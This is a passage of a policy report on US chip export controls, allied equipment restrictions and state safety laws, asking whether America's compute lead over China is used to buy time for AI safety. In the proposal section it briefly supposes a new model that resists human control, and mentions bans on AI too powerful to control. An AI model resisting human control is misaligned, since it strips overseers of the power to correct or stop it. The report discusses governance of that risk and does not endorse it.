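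The accord may still be useful if the government later wants a slowdown. Its five developers compete with one another, and none could easily slow down alone for long. If all five already had outside auditors, checking whether they kept to a common limit would be easier. But Trump showed no interest in such a limit that autumn. In November he opposed global regulation of AI, and Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead.

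Congress had not combined safety duties and chip controls in one law by early December. Casar and Sanders wanted to ban AI too powerful for people to control, and Amodei wanted a law to limit the speed of automated AI research. Neither proposal requires a particular lead over China, although Amodei argued that the United States could take reasonable precautions because of its lead.

A law that did join the two could tighten the chip controls and, in return, require American developers to use some of the time gained for safety. For example, it could require every American developer to stop training stronger models for up to three months if the lead reached 12 months and tests found that a new model resisted human control. This would commit the government in advance to using part of the lead for safety, and give people who support the controls for that purpose a reason to believe it would happen.

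### What the allies did

The Netherlands and Japan helped create the compute lead, because their companies make some of the machines that chip factories need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Chhabra told senators that the first Trump administration urged the Dutch to keep these machines from China, and that the Biden administration worked with allies to restrict many more kinds of equipment. Japan and the Netherlands both introduced new license requirements in 2023.

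That March, the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the controls were meant to keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, avoid unwanted dependence on other countries and preserve Dutch technological leadership. These reasons are close to the American ones and do not include gaining time for AI safety.

The United States needed help from the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking equipment from China. Neither country had a leading AI developer of its own to slow down, and their leaders could have offered that help on condition that American developers accepted binding safety tests. There is no public sign that either country did.

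The United States could have made a similar demand of its allies. Under the diffusion rule, companies in 18 favored countries and territories, including Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, could have bought the best chips with few restrictions. The bureau chose places whose governments had taken steps to prevent smuggling and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. It did not list safety laws for AI developers as a criterion.

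The United Kingdom and the European Union did more on safety than on chips. In 2023 Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models with the companies' agreement. Britain also tried to make AI safer by working with China, the country the chip controls were meant to hold back. It invited China to that year's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where China signed a joint declaration on the risks.

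The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI apply to any company that offers a model in Europe, whether it is American or Chinese. A developer's duties under these rules do not depend on the size of the American lead over China, so European regulators can demand safety work without first deciding how large a lead is enough.

### Safety policy that survived the race

Officials who cited the race to argue against safety rules did not always succeed. In 2025, the year Sacks put the lead at three to six months, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law despite federal pressure against state rules. The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but kept it as the main point of contact for companies that want the government to test their models.

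These cases count against the claim that fear of China blocks every safety measure. They also count against a strong version of Amodei's argument, because legislators passed safety laws while the lead was short. They best fit Alexander's explanation that testing and reporting slow development so little that a country can require them with almost any lead.

No government has ordered a slowdown of several months. Supporters of a safety margin can fairly reply that the United States has never had the two-year lead that Amodei imagined, and that a government may be saving a shorter lead for a more dangerous stage. Anthropic has published a condition under which it would use a significant lead to wait, but it did not define "significant". Sullivan and Chhabra asked for the largest lead possible, Sacks wanted to keep every month of it, and none of them said how large a lead would allow the United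 States to begin slowing down.
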